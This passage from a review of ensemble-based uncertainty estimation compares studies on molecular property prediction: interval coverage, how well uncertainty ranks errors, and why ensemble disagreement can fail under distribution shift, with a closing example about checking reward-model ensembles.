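Label noise matters again when networks predict a molecule's measured properties. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets. Their 90% intervals contained the true value only 34% to 84% of the time. The networks did not predict noise variance, so intervals based on their disagreement leave out both label noise and the error the networks share.

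*Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested how well uncertainty ranks errors by discarding the most uncertain predictions, using ensembles whose members also predicted a noise variance. The average error of the remaining predictions was moderately lower. The reduction was smallest for lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), and the study suggests noisy labels as one reason.

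*The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) comes closest to the pattern Gleave and Irving reported. It predicted how drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures change gene activity. After a single rescaling, an interval of one standard deviation contained the true value 68.0% of the time, almost exactly the ideal rate. But the correlation between the stated uncertainty and the size of the error was only 0.33.

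An ideal ensemble whose spread varies only modestly would have a correlation about as low, so that correlation isn't necessarily a sign of poor uncertainty estimates. The study also sorted its 42 million predictions into ten groups by estimated uncertainty, and the average error rose steadily across the groups, roughly in line with the uncertainty. The estimates therefore seem to have been informative about the average error in a group, even though they were a poor guide to the error in any single prediction. They included predicted noise as well as disagreement, so the result doesn't show how well disagreement alone would do.

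Studies also differ in what they mean by calibration. *ElemeNet* (2026) uses the term for the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which only tests how well uncertainty ranks the errors. By that measure, ensemble disagreement about molecular energies did better than distance from the training data, as it did in Vakalis's two transfer tests.

### Why the results differ

Some of the gap between 0.33 and 0.87 probably comes from differences between the test sets. In the study with the highest correlation, force errors varied by a factor of 100 even among cases with the same confidence score. Such wide variation makes a high correlation easier to reach, as with the ideal ensembles described earlier.

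The effect of distance from the training data varies. Disagreement ranked errors better on higher-energy molecules, but it no longer ranked them under random robot actions. For the carbon crystals, disagreement first rose with distance and then often fell. A test on mildly unfamiliar cases therefore can't show that disagreement will still predict errors on very unfamiliar ones.

Disagreement may also fail to rise with the error when the members ignore the input that reveals a change. An estate car's shape is part of the input, and disagreement rose with the error, though not enough. The slippery floor was visible only in motion that the predictors ignored, so disagreement fell while the error nearly tripled. Before relying on an ensemble, developers can check for this by altering the relevant part of the input and seeing whether the predictions change. For a reward model, they could change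 a number in a summary so that it no longer matches the source. If no member's score changes, the members' agreement gives no information about whether the numbers are right.
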